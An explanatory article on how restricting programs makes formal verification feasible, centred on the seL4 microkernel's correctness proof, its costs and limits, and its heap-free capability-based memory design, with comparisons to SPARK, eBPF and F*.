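# Designing software for verifiability: seL4, SPARK Ada and restricted languages

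## Why programs are restricted before they are proved

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program satisfies a stated property for all inputs, including those that engineers did not think to test. The property comes from a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do.

Engineers have proved only a small amount of real software correct in this sense. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who worked mainly on formal methods until 2015 and then turned to testing, attributes the field's limited practical impact almost entirely to problems of scale. Some developers have responded by planning for the proof before they write the program, and by giving up features that would make the proof harder. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did without a kernel heap, the pool from which programs usually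 draw memory as they run. SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language, limits what programmers may do with pointers. Linux lets users load small eBPF programs into its kernel, but only after an automatic check that rejects many of them. Cryptographers have written code in F*, a language built for proofs, using only a restricted part that translates into C. Each of these restrictions reduces speed or convenience, or adds effort. Developers accept them partly because of a theorem about what automatic checkers can do, and partly because of how fast proofs grow.

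### Rice's theorem and the ways around it

A text search can show whether a program contains an if-statement, but questions about what a program does when it runs are harder. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

A perfect checker for almost any kind of program behaviour would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever divides by zero. Take any program P, and build a new program that runs P inside an interpreter, which catches any division by zero that P attempts, and then divides one by zero. The new program divides by zero if and only if P stops, so running the tool on it would reveal whether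 P stops. The tool therefore cannot exist.

Therefore, no checker for arbitrary programs can be automatic, sound and conclusive at once. A sound checker never accepts a program that violates the property. A conclusive checker always reaches a verdict and accepts every program that satisfies the property.

Tool builders can narrow the class of programs. Rice's theorem is about programs in general and does not apply to a sufficiently simple subset of them. For example, if every loop in a language runs a fixed number of times and no function can call itself, then every program in that language stops. Tool builders can also accept false rejections. A checker might track only the range in which each variable lies. If x lies between 0 and 10 and the program sets y to x, then x − y + 1 is always 1 and dividing by it is safe. But the checker computes a range of −9 to 11 for that expression and rejects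 the program because the range includes zero. Finally, people can supply the proof by hand, since checking a finished proof is mechanical even when finding one is not. Most projects combine all of these approaches.

The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but this is of limited help in practice. A single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, and Donaldson notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of a system's components, so searching all of them soon becomes infeasible.

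### Reasoning about a loop

Most verification tools build on a method that Tony Hoare published in 1969, which attaches logical statements to points in a program. A precondition must hold before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what the code then guarantees after it. A loop needs a further statement, an invariant, which is a statement about the program's state that every operation must preserve; here the operation is one pass through the loop. The following program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

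```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The precondition is that n is a whole number and not negative. The postcondition is s = n(n+1)/2. Running the program for a thousand values of n would confirm a thousand cases. The invariant s = i(i+1)/2, together with i ≤ n, settles all cases with three checks:

- Before the loop starts, s and i are both 0, and 0 = 0·1/2. Also 0 ≤ n, by the precondition.
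- Suppose the invariant holds and the loop runs once more. The new i is i + 1, and the new s is i(i+1)/2 + (i+1), which equals (i+1)(i+2)/2. That is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i was below n, the new i is at most n.
- When the loop ends, i is no longer below n, and the invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n and s = n(n+1)/2.

The loop does end, because n − i falls by one with each pass.

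This argument treats s as a mathematical whole number, but a computer stores s in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit variable holds at most 2,147,483,647. The sum for n = 65,535 is 2,147,450,880, which fits, but the sum for n = 65,536 is 2,147,516,416, which is too large. A verifier that models machine arithmetic will reject the program until someone strengthens the precondition to n ≤ 65,535. Handling details like this is a good part of real verification work and provides much of its value.

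None of the three checks contains a loop any more. Each is an ordinary formula, so the checking can be automated. A verifier turns the annotated program into such formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many, but not all, logical formulas about numbers, arrays and bit patterns. Donaldson describes how renaming an identifier or reordering assertions can make a solver fail on a proof that succeeded the day before, and cites reports from Amazon Web Services of verified code that stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. When an argument is too intricate for a solver, people can write the proof themselves in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which checks it mechanically. Almost any argument can be checked this way, if someone has the time to work it out in full.

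A person, not the solver, came up with the invariant in the example. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) observes that even fully automated provers need significant input from their users, and it lists invariants first. This invariant was easy to find and check because nothing outside the loop can change s or i. If another thread, or a pointer held elsewhere in the program, could write to s, the second check would not be enough until someone had shown that the other code also preserves the invariant. Many restrictions on verified software exist to rule out such interference in advance.

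### Refinement and the trusted computing base

Engineers specify an operating system with an abstract model of the whole system, because a single closed formula is not enough. They then prove refinement, which means that the model allows every behaviour of a more detailed version. For example, a model might let the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. Code that always takes the first thread in a queue of ready threads refines this model, but code that sometimes picks a thread still waiting for a message does not. When the detailed version is the implementation, the proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the implementation behaves only as its specification allows. This is the core of what seL4's developers proved about its C code.

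Refinement is hard work, but once it is done, many properties proved about the short abstract model also hold for the long, detailed program. Klein and colleagues found seL4's security properties much easier and faster to prove on the abstract specification than they would have been on the code.

Every such proof rests on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but has not been proved correct. For the summing program, this includes the processor, the compiler, the verifier that produced the formulas and the solver that decided them. Project teams can reduce this base, for instance by checking the compiler's output against the source, but they cannot eliminate it. The proof also depends on someone writing down the right property, which is easier to get wrong than it looks.

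microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, whose group at UNSW Sydney developed seL4, takes a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order and as long as the input. Then a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on passes. If every output element must also occur in the input, sorting [1, 0, 1] may still give [0, 0, 1]. Only a further condition, that each number occurs equally often in both lists, captures what people mean by sorting. The code is the same throughout, while the statement to prove becomes longer at each step and the proof longer with it. Heiser's conclusion is that the usual yardstick, lines of proof per line of code, means very little.

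### How proofs grow

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that proof size grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement proved. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of Isabelle proof, taken from four parts of the seL4 verification and two large software proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle developments.

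Matichuk's doctoral thesis, *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), gives the measurements in full. The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions needed to write it, including those they depend on. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma and every lemma it uses from the same project. On these raw counts, a quadratic curve fitted the six projects unevenly, with R² (a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect) between 0.154 and 0.845. The fit was worst for the proof about information flow in seL4, where many lemmas mentioned the kernel's whole abstract specification while making a general point that did not depend on it. They therefore counted as huge statements with tiny proofs. When Matichuk left out definitions that a proof never used, R² rose to between 0.694 and 0.937. Linear and exponential curves fitted badly, and a cubic curve fitted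 barely better than the quadratic.

Nobody can tell which definitions a proof will use until the proof exists, so the corrected curve explains finished projects better than it forecasts new ones. The rule also doesn't hold for proofs in general. Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* on all 215 articles then in the archive, and only about 50, mostly on software verification, had an R² above 0.7. Even among the best-fitting articles, the coefficient on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For a statement of size 100, that term alone would come to between 700 and about 213,000 lines. So the shape of the curve seems fairly dependable for software within one project, but the coefficient does not carry over from one project to the next.

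Matichuk also gives counterexamples. A few lines of code that assert Fermat's Last Theorem would need a very long proof, while a tangled program of 100,000 lines whose entry point returns at once would need almost none. He expects most software to lie far from both extremes. He explains the quadratic relationship by noting that if n properties must hold over k lines of code, and each line needs an argument for each property, the proof needs about n × k lines. Bigger systems tend to have both more properties and more code. Effort should grow the same way, because earlier work on seL4 by the same group had found that the person-weeks spent on a proof rise in proportion to its length. Matichuk puts seL4 at around 10,000 lines of code and over 500,000 lines of proof, counting all the related proofs, and estimates that a system of 100,000 lines would need tens of millions of lines of proof. All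 of these data come from proofs that people wrote in Isabelle. Heiser concedes on his blog that nobody has shown the same relationship for proofs by SMT solver, though he finds it intuitive there as well.

Engineers usually deal with complexity by splitting a system into modules, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calculates how much this could reduce verification effort. If verifying a specification of size n takes effort of about n², then verifying k separate modules of size n/k takes k × (n/k)² = n²/k, which is 1/k of the original. With n = 100, a single proof takes 10,000 units of effort, while five modules of size 20 take 400 each, or 2,000 in total.

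Heiser calls this highly optimistic. The module specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original, because each must now describe its interface to the others, and someone must also prove that the modules together do what the whole should. If the interfaces increase each module's specification from 20 to 30, the total is 4,500, more than twice the predicted 2,000, though splitting is still well worth it. On these assumptions, and ignoring the final combining proof, splitting into k modules no longer reduces the total once each module's specification has grown by a factor of √k.

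The larger difficulty is that some programs cannot be divided into parts that can be verified separately. A microkernel is an operating-system kernel reduced to the few mechanisms that must run with full hardware privilege, and these mechanisms are highly interdependent. Each feature of seL4 relies on and modifies data structures that other features use, so each invariant must be proved for each feature, and a large part of the effort went into invariants that span the whole kernel. The designers of seL4 gained from modularity earlier, when they decided what to leave out of the kernel. Heiser reports that many of the drivers and services that run on top of seL4 have fewer than 500 lines of code. Because the kernel isolates them from each other, engineers can verify them one at a time, and first trials with automated tools suggest that this is feasible.

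### Where a restriction can sit

If proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length, a specification that is 30 per cent shorter needs about half the proof. Removing an interaction between two parts can save as much effort as removing a part. The systems that have tried this differ a good deal in who makes the cuts and how they enforce them.

A restriction can be part of one program's design. C allows a kernel to have a heap, but seL4 lacks one because its designers chose a different way of handling memory. Designers can fit such a restriction closely to their program and change other parts to make up for what they lost. However, it doesn't help people writing other programs, and those who build on the program have to work within it.

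A programming language can impose the restrictions instead, as SPARK does. Coding standards that forbid parts of C do the same less strictly. The restrictions then apply to every program in the language, including those whose authors never intend a full proof, and a tool can enforce them line by line. A programmer who needs a forbidden feature has to rewrite the algorithm without it or write that part in another language, outside the proof.

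The last possibility is a checker that runs when code is loaded, as in Linux. The code may be untrusted or malicious, and no proof engineer is available to help verify it. The checker must therefore be automatic, and it must be sound to guarantee protection. By Rice's theorem, it will either reject some harmless programs or accept only a language too weak to express everything its users want to write.

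## The proof that seL4's C code does what its specification says

The designers of seL4 restricted only their own program, so they could choose each restriction to suit the proof they planned. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, Heiser and eleven co-authors reported a machine-checked proof of functional correctness for the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. They knew of no earlier such proof for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. The proof has two stages, because the team put an intermediate description of the kernel between the specification and the C code.

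### Three descriptions of one kernel

The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does but not how it is implemented. It defines what a user program can observe, down to the binary format of arguments and error reports, but represents the kernel's internal data as simple structures such as sets, lists and trees. Where an operation has several acceptable results, the specification allows all of them.

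The scheduler, for example, is the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next. In the abstract specification, it can switch to any thread that is ready to run or to the idle thread, which occupies the processor when there is nothing to do. Thread priorities do not affect the choice.

The executable specification settles how the kernel chooses. It keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches the queues in order:

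```
for each priority, from highest to lowest:
    for each thread in the queue for that priority:
        if the thread is ready to run, switch to it and stop
        otherwise take it out of the queue
switch to the idle thread
```

The queues duplicate information already stored in the threads' own states. They make the search fast, but the team had to prove that the duplicate stays consistent with the original.

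Heiser's team wrote a prototype kernel in Haskell, a functional programming language that makes side effects explicit, and used a tool to translate it automatically into the executable specification in Isabelle. The operating-system developers could run the prototype, and they linked it to a hardware simulator and ran part of an existing embedded operating system on top of it. The team also restricted the Haskell code, making little use of lazy evaluation, which postpones a computation until something needs its result, and proving that every function terminates. A mistake in the translator would not undermine the final theorem, which is about the C code and the translated definitions in Isabelle, not the Haskell code.

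The developers could not ship the Haskell prototype as the kernel. Haskell programs need a runtime system that is much bigger than seL4 and would also have needed verifying, and it relies on garbage collection, which is unsuitable for real-time work. So the developers rewrote the kernel in C by hand. Generating the C automatically would have simplified the proof but ruled out most fine-grained optimisation.

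In C, a queue is a linked list of thread control blocks, the records that hold each thread's details, and each block points to its neighbours. The function that changes a thread's priority first removes the thread from the queue for its old priority, if it is in one. If the thread is ready to run, the function then adds it to the queue for the new priority; if not, it marks the thread as no longer queued. Last, it records the new priority. Removing a thread takes more than one write to memory. Between the writes, one neighbour already points past the thread while the other still points to it, so the invariant that describes a well-formed list is briefly false. The proof has to show that the function restores the invariant before any other code relies on it.

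### Matching every step

The team proved refinement by forward simulation. This technique uses a relation R that holds between a state s of the detailed system and a state σ of the abstract system when both describe the same situation. For the scheduler, R requires both states to have the same current thread and the same ready threads. The proof must show that whenever R holds between s and σ and the detailed system can move from s to a new state s′, the abstract system can move from σ to some state σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If the two systems start in related states, every run of the detailed system therefore has a matching abstract run.

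Suppose thread A has priority 5 and is waiting for a message but is still in its scheduler queue, while threads B and C have priority 3 and are ready. The scheduler in the executable specification finds that A is not ready, removes it from the queue, moves down to priority 3 and switches to B. This matches a step in the abstract specification, where the set of ready threads is {B, C} and the scheduler may pick B. Removing A from its queue needs no matching step because the abstract scheduler has no queues. If a programmer had left out the check that a thread is ready, the scheduler would have switched to A, which no abstract step does, and the proof would fail at this point.

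The second stage relates the executable specification to the C code in the same way. Here R connects a list, such as [B, C], with a chain of control blocks in memory that represents the same list. The proof shows that after the C code's pointer writes, the chain matches the list the executable specification computes. Because refinement is transitive, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

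The abstract specification allows the scheduler to choose the idle thread even when other threads are ready, so a kernel that always idled would satisfy this part of it. The executable specification rules that out, and because the C code also refines the executable specification, seL4 does follow its thread priorities. But any proof about the order in which threads run has to start from the executable specification.

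The theorem covers all user programs, including buggy and malicious ones, because Heiser's team modelled a running program as able to change any memory it has access to in any way. They strengthened the simulation technique to prove that the kernel never does anything C leaves undefined. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel therefore cannot crash or read through a null pointer. The team also proved that every system call finishes.

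### The part of C that the proof accepts

To prove anything about C code, the team needed a mathematical definition of what C code does. They modelled memory at a low level, as a function from addresses to bytes, and allowed pointer arithmetic and unsafe casts between pointer types, which kernels need. Each access through a pointer requires a proof that the pointer is correctly aligned and not null, which is usually easy. Heiser and his co-authors described the accepted subset of C as a compromise between convenience for the proof and what the kernel programmers would put up with.

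The ban with the widest effect is on taking the address of a local variable. If no pointer can refer to a local variable, the prover can assume that writes through pointers leave all local variables unchanged. Without the ban, someone would have to prove this for each write. The ban is inconvenient because C functions commonly return a large result by writing it into a local variable of the caller. The seL4 programmers instead returned whole structures or used pointers to global variables. Using globals adds proof work, since a global variable usually needs an invariant that the whole kernel must preserve.

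C also does not specify the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. In `x = f() - g()`, if f and g both change the same global variable, the result can depend on which call the compiler puts first. The verifier accepts an expression like `f() - g()` only with a proof that the functions have no side effects, and Isabelle finds this proof automatically.

The subset excludes four more features: calls through function pointers, goto, switch cases that fall through into the next case, and unions, which let a program read the same bytes as different types. The seL4 proof proceeds function by function, and at each call it uses the precondition and postcondition of the function called. When the call goes through a pointer, the prover must first establish which functions it could point to. Hoare's method follows the structure of the program, but a goto can jump into the middle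 of a block, where the proof has established no precondition. With fall-through, the proof of a case must cover both ways of reaching its code. Unions break the assumption that a piece of memory has one type, which keeps most reasoning about pointers short. Heiser's team wrote that they could easily have lifted some restrictions and that support for unions was possible, but seL4 did not need the features.

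In one case the restriction led to faster code. Kernels often pack several small values into one machine word, and the team did not trust the GCC compiler to lay out such bitfields predictably. They wrote a small tool that generates the C code, its specification, and a proof that the two agree. On ARM processors, the generated code was smaller and faster than GCC's code for C's own bitfields.

### From C to the binary

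In 2009 the team had to assume that GCC compiled the kernel correctly. GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and might contain a bug, or it might be based on a different interpretation of the C standard from the one used in the proof. For example, the standard leaves the result undefined when signed addition overflows, so a compiler may treat `x + 1 > x` as always true for a signed `x`. In a proof that assumed that numbers wrap around, the comparison would be false for the largest possible `x`.

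Translation validation removes this assumption without any proof about GCC itself. In his 2026 overview of the kernel, Heiser describes a separate set of tools that take the binary GCC has produced and prove that it behaves as the functional-correctness proof assumes the C code behaves. The tools rely on a formal description of the processor's instructions. GCC may still have bugs, but if one shows up in this binary, the check fails and the developers find out before they ship the kernel. They must run the check again for each new binary, whereas a compiler with its own correctness proof would need that proof only once.

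### What the proof took

The figures below, which Heiser and his co-authors reported in 2009, show how unevenly the work fell.

| | Abstract specification | Executable specification | C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Isabelle | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 8,700 lines of C |
| Size in Isabelle | 4,900 lines | 13,000 lines | 15,000 lines |
| Invariants | about 75 | about 80 | 0 |
| Proof of refinement from the level above | none | 110,000 lines, 8 person-years | 55,000 lines, under 3 person-years |

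The proof came to about 200,000 lines, including supporting libraries and generated proofs. The work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, and another 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel, including the Haskell prototype, took 2.2 person-years.

About 80 per cent of the effort in the first stage went into proving invariants, and 20 per cent into showing that the two specifications correspond. The team proved more than 150 invariants. Some concern memory, for example that kernel objects do not overlap. Others concern types, for example that a reference to a thread control block does point to one, or data structures such as linked lists. The largest share of the work went into invariants specific to seL4's algorithms. A simple one is that the idle thread is always in the idle state and no other thread ever is.

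The second stage took less effort because it needed no new invariants about the C code. The executable specification already contained nearly every detail of the implementation, so the team could prove the difficult facts about that specification, where reasoning is easier, and then show only that the C code corresponds to it.

The first stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Around half of them fixed errors in the design or its algorithms, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. The C stage exposed 144 defects and led to another 54 code changes that helped the proof. Most of the defects were slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For instance, the ARM interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active,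 but in one place the code checked for zero.

Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and a port to x86 processors had turned up 16 defects. The proof found another 144, which shows that a kernel already in use still contained many simple mistakes. The comparison does not show how well testing works, because nobody had set out to test the kernel systematically.

The changes made for the proof matter more for design. Heiser and his co-authors wrote that they could not have finished in the time available without the freedom to rearrange the kernel in discussion with its designers, which a team verifying a finished, fixed kernel would not have had.

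The seL4 team estimated that a similar new kernel would need 8 person-years in total, 6 of them for proof. That total is about twice what a standard cost model predicts for ordinary development of a system of that size. The team had just built the tools, so the estimate probably applies less well to a team starting without them. They also compared their work with certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. At a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, certifying seL4 at the scheme's second-highest level would have cost $87 million, without a proof of functional correctness. In 2026, Heiser still thought that effort on this scale made sense only for software that many systems reuse.

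### What a change costs

A proof applies only to the version of the code it was written for. The seL4 developers changed the kernel while they were verifying it, and Heiser's team reported how much work several of the changes took. Local optimisations that did not affect the kernel's visible behaviour needed little effort to verify again, roughly in proportion to their size. A new system call that combined a short sequence of existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, ARM page tables and address spaces was a much larger job. It changed 12 per cent of the Haskell code and added another 37 per cent, and re-verification took one and a half to two person-years, or about 32 per cent of the effort spent until then.

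The most instructive case was a much smaller change to capabilities, the unforgeable references through which seL4 controls access. Each capability names an object and grants specific rights to it. After finishing the first stage of the proof, the developers added reply capabilities, which let a program that has received a request answer the caller efficiently. The change touched less than 5 per cent of the code, but re-verification took about one person-year, 17 per cent of the original proof effort. The kernel creates a reply capability when a message arrives and deletes it as soon as the receiver has used it. Previously, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on that. The team now had to prove that those conditions held on many new paths through the code, and on some paths they did not hold. The team had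 to write special-case proofs or weaken the invariants, and then prove each changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

So the number of invariants a change disturbs is a better guide to the effort it requires than the number of lines changed. The same holds for newer work. The largest feature added to seL4 since is a configuration for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less critical ones. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, finished the configuration's functional-correctness proof for RISC-V processors in 2026, after years of work. The proof for 64-bit Arm is still under way. As a result, users who needed the feature had to run an unverified kernel for some years. By Heiser's count, the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines in total by 2026.

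### Outside the proof

The compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base, but other things are. The proof assumes that the hardware works as documented, so it offers no protection against Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. It also assumes that the code that starts the kernel is correct, about 1,200 lines in 2009, along with some 600 lines of assembly, including the code that saves one thread's registers and loads another's. The proof does not cover cache management. It applies only to certain configurations (combinations of processor type and build options), none of which runs on multiple processor cores.

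seL4's release notes give some idea of how much these gaps matter. Version 13.0.0 (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash in an unverified multicore configuration for virtual machines on Arm. The proof rules out such faults in the configurations it covers. Version 14.0.0 (2025) fixed another crash, present since version 4.0.0, in unverified x86 configurations.

Faults in verified configurations are more troubling, and the notes for version 16.0.0 of seL4 (2026), released on 22 July, describe two. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough authority could ask the kernel to perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer mapped. The kernel did not check for this, and the whole system crashed. The fault was present in all previous versions, and the developers rated it critical. The other fault occurred on Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which lets the kernel host virtual machines. The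 kernel failed to save a register properly when switching between threads, so one thread could overwrite another's value. The developers rated this fault medium. The most serious fault fixed in the release, which let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it run their own code inside the kernel, affected only unverified x86 configurations.

The theorem assumes that cache maintenance and thread switching are correct, so the two Arm faults do not contradict it. Heiser and his co-authors had warned in 2009 that the cache functions were harmless only if the kernel used them correctly. They relied on ordinary testing to check this, and noted that a more detailed model of the machine would allow a proof. But the 32-bit Arm version had been able to crash for as long as it had existed, so a user who had been told that a verified kernel cannot crash would have been misinformed.

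Version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, fixed faults in unverified configurations. The developers also audited the code in verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. In its announcement, the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic, the AI company, for reporting some of the problems, but did not say how many Anthropic had reported, how serious they were or how it had found them. The Foundation mentioned no fault in proved code and recommended that all users upgrade.

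## Memory allocation moved out of the seL4 kernel

Heiser and his co-authors traced many of the invariants in the seL4 proof to two operations: removing a kernel object and reusing its memory for an object of another type. In most other code, proving that every reference still points to an object of the expected type was fairly easy, and Isabelle did much of that work automatically. How a kernel allocates and reclaims memory therefore greatly affects how hard it is to verify. seL4's designers moved decisions about memory out of the kernel.

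### The trouble with a kernel heap

A kernel needs memory for its own records, such as a control block for each thread and page tables for each process. Page tables tell the processor where in physical memory each part of a process's address space lies. A conventional kernel allocates this memory from its heap whenever a system call needs it.

An allocation from a kernel heap can fail. If a system call allocates a control block and the heap runs out before it can allocate a page table, the kernel has to free the control block and remove it from any list it is already on. The proof has to show that this clean-up restores every invariant. Every call that allocates memory has failure paths like this, and testers seldom exercise them.

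The kernel may also free memory that it still has a pointer to. Suppose a thread exits and the kernel frees its control block, but a scheduler queue still points to it. If the kernel then uses the same memory for a page table, a later write to the dead thread's priority changes an entry in that table and could give a process access to another process's memory. To rule this out, the proof must account for every pointer in the kernel each time the kernel frees memory.

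All programs draw on the same kernel heap, so one program that keeps creating threads can use it up and make everyone else's requests fail. *Kernel Design for Isolation and Assurance of Physical Memory* (Elkaduwe, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2008) discusses the usual remedies. Fixed quotas have to cover each program's peak demand, so much of the memory goes unused. Some kernels treat their memory as a cache and move records out to user programs or disk when it fills up. Requests then succeed, but one program's requests can push out another's records and delay its next system call, which is a problem for real-time systems.

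Elkaduwe and his co-authors also expected that no single allocation policy would suit every embedded device. A control loop needs guaranteed memory, while a guest copy of Linux can best manage its own. A verified kernel can't easily offer a choice of heaps, because changing something so basic means redoing much of the proof. They concluded that the kernel should contain as little allocation policy as possible. According to the 2009 paper, the designers mostly wanted precise guarantees about memory use, and easier verification was a further benefit.

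### Capabilities

seL4 controls memory in the same way as every other resource, through capabilities. The kernel keeps these references in tables of slots, and a process refers to a capability by the address of its slot. Processes cannot write to the slots directly, so they cannot forge a capability in the way that a C program can turn any number into a pointer. A process can copy a capability and remove rights from the copy, but it can never add any. It can also send a capability to another process, provided that the capability it uses for sending carries a right named Grant.

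Mainstream operating systems instead compare the identity of the program making a request with a list of permissions attached to the object. Someone can exploit this to trick a privileged program, in what is known as a confused deputy attack. Suppose a compiler service has permission to write to a billing file, and a client names that file as the place for its output. The operating system checks the service's permission and allows the write. On seL4, the client would have to supply a capability for the output file, and it has none for the billing file. Heiser wrote in his 2026 overview that all mainstream operating systems are vulnerable to this kind of attack.

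### From untyped memory to kernel objects

When seL4 starts, it reserves memory for its own code, its global data and a single stack. It then creates the first user process and gives it capabilities to all the remaining memory. This memory is "untyped", meaning it has no assigned use yet. Each untyped region's size is a power of two, and its start address is a multiple of that size.

The only operation on an untyped capability is retyping, which turns part of its memory region into one or more objects of a chosen type. A process can create page tables, thread control blocks, tables of capability slots, or smaller untyped regions to pass to other processes. It can also create frames, which hold ordinary program data. Frames are the only objects that processes can map into their address spaces, and they never contain kernel data.

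When the kernel retypes memory, it ensures that each new object lies wholly inside the untyped region and does not overlap any other object. It keeps a watermark for each untyped capability, which marks how much of the region is in use, and places each new object at the next suitably aligned address above the watermark. In lecture slides, the Barkhausen Institut, a research institute in Dresden, describes this as a simple bump allocator. A proof of a heap allocator would also have to cover finding, splitting and merging the gaps between objects.

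Retyping gives the process a capability with full rights to each new object. The kernel records this capability as a child of the untyped one, and records a copy of the new capability as a child of the original. These records form the capability derivation tree. The kernel has no heap to store the tree in, so it keeps the links in the capability slots. In the 2008 design, the links took up two machine words, which doubled the size of a capability to four. The *seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) gives slot sizes of 16 bytes on 32-bit machines and 32 bytes on 64-bit machines, which is still four words. The links form a doubly linked list, and the kernel compares neighbouring entries to work out whether one is the parent of the other.

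A process gets memory back by revoking a capability. Revocation deletes all the capability's descendants, whichever processes hold them, but leaves the capability itself in place. When the kernel deletes the last capability to an object, it destroys the object and clears any remaining references to it in the kernel. The tree lets the kernel recognise the last capability without counting references, which is useful because some objects have no room for a counter. A page table on a 64-bit machine, for example, has 512 entries of 8 bytes each, which fill its 4,096 bytes exactly. Revocation can take a long time, so the kernel can pause it to handle interrupts.

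### Reusing a region

Suppose a process on a 64-bit machine holds an untyped capability for an 8 KiB (8,192-byte) region. A page table needs 4 KiB. The manual doesn't give the size of a thread control block, which is set by a constant in seL4's library, so assume it is 2 KiB.

| Step | Watermark afterwards | Descendants of the untyped capability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none |
| Retype into a page table, bytes 0 to 4,095 | 4,096 | page table |
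| Retype into a thread control block, bytes 4,096 to 6,143 | 6,144 | page table, thread |
| Copy the thread capability to a second process | 6,144 | page table, thread, copy |
| Try to create another page table; this fails, with 2,048 bytes left | 6,144 | page table, thread, copy |
| Revoke the untyped capability | 6,144 | none |
| Retype into two page tables, bytes 0 to 8,191 | 8,192 | two page tables |

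Revocation destroys the thread and empties the slot that held the copy in the second process. The watermark doesn't move until the next retype, when the kernel finds that the untyped capability has no children, fills the whole region with zeros and starts allocating again from the beginning of the region. The zeros prevent old data from leaking into the new objects.

Allocating objects in the wrong order can waste memory. If the process had created the thread control block first, the page table would have had to start at byte 4,096, because it must be aligned to its own size, and 2,048 bytes would have been wasted. The official seL4 tutorial *Untyped* therefore recommends allocating the largest objects first.

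The watermark also prevents a process from reusing part of a region. If the process deletes only the page table, its 4 KiB cannot be reused while the thread exists. A process that needs to reclaim the two objects separately can first split the region into two 4 KiB untyped regions, each with its own watermark, and create one object in each.

### Why a check for children is enough

Before it reuses a region, the kernel must be certain that nothing anywhere still refers to the old objects. Searching the whole of memory would take far too long. Instead, the kernel checks only whether the untyped capability has any children, which takes a simple pointer comparison. Heiser and his co-authors gave a simplified version of the argument that this is safe. It uses the following invariants:

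- If an object is live, meaning that it contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere in memory.
- If a capability points to a kernel object inside the region of an untyped capability, then it is a descendant of that untyped capability.
- If one untyped capability covers part of another's region, then it is a descendant of the other.
- If an object x refers to an object y, then y contains a reference through which the kernel can find x, directly or indirectly.

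If an untyped capability has no children, no object elsewhere in the kernel can still point to an old thread control block in its region. If an object x did point to such a block y, then y would contain a reference leading back to x, which would make y live. Every live object has a capability to it, and because y lies inside the region, its capability would have to be a descendant of the untyped capability, which has no descendants.

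The invariant about overlapping untyped capabilities rules out another process holding a capability to a smaller piece of the same region and creating its own objects there. An untyped capability to a larger region that includes this one is also safe, because it has at least one descendant, so the kernel will not reset its watermark.

The check takes little work at run time because most of the work is in the proof, which must show that every kernel operation preserves all of these invariants, including the deletion that relies on them. This helps explain why reply capabilities, which the kernel creates and deletes as messages pass, took so much work to re-verify. The full proof must also handle exceptions. For example, the kernel may leave some references in Arm page tables dangling for a while, but only with a proof that it never uses them.

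### What the design gives and what it leaves to others

Because seL4 has no heap, the kernel cannot run out of memory. A process that wants the kernel to create an object must supply the memory, so a program that keeps creating threads uses up only its own memory. The first process can also divide the memory among several managers that each run part of the system, and can later remove any part by revoking its capabilities.

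Heiser's claim that denial-of-service attacks are impossible covers only memory, because sharing processor time needs a separate mechanism. The manual says more cautiously that the design avoids many such attacks. The kernel still has a fixed number of identifiers for distinguishing address spaces, a limitation that the manual says future versions will remove.

Moving allocation to user level need not make a system slower. Elkaduwe and colleagues compared Linux on an experimental kernel with the new memory design to Linux on an existing system based on L4, the family of microkernels from which seL4 descends. The time to handle a page fault fell from 34.4 to 18.7 microseconds, and the time to create a process with fork fell from 4,570 to 3,083 microseconds. But the older system sent every request that used kernel memory through a central server outside the kernel, whereas the new design let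 Linux create kernel objects from its own untyped memory. The experiment therefore shows how much going through that server slowed Linux down, and is weak evidence of how the design compares with a kernel heap. The gains were much smaller on operations that allocated no kernel memory, and the researchers noted that hand-written assembly code in the new kernel had given it an advantage there.

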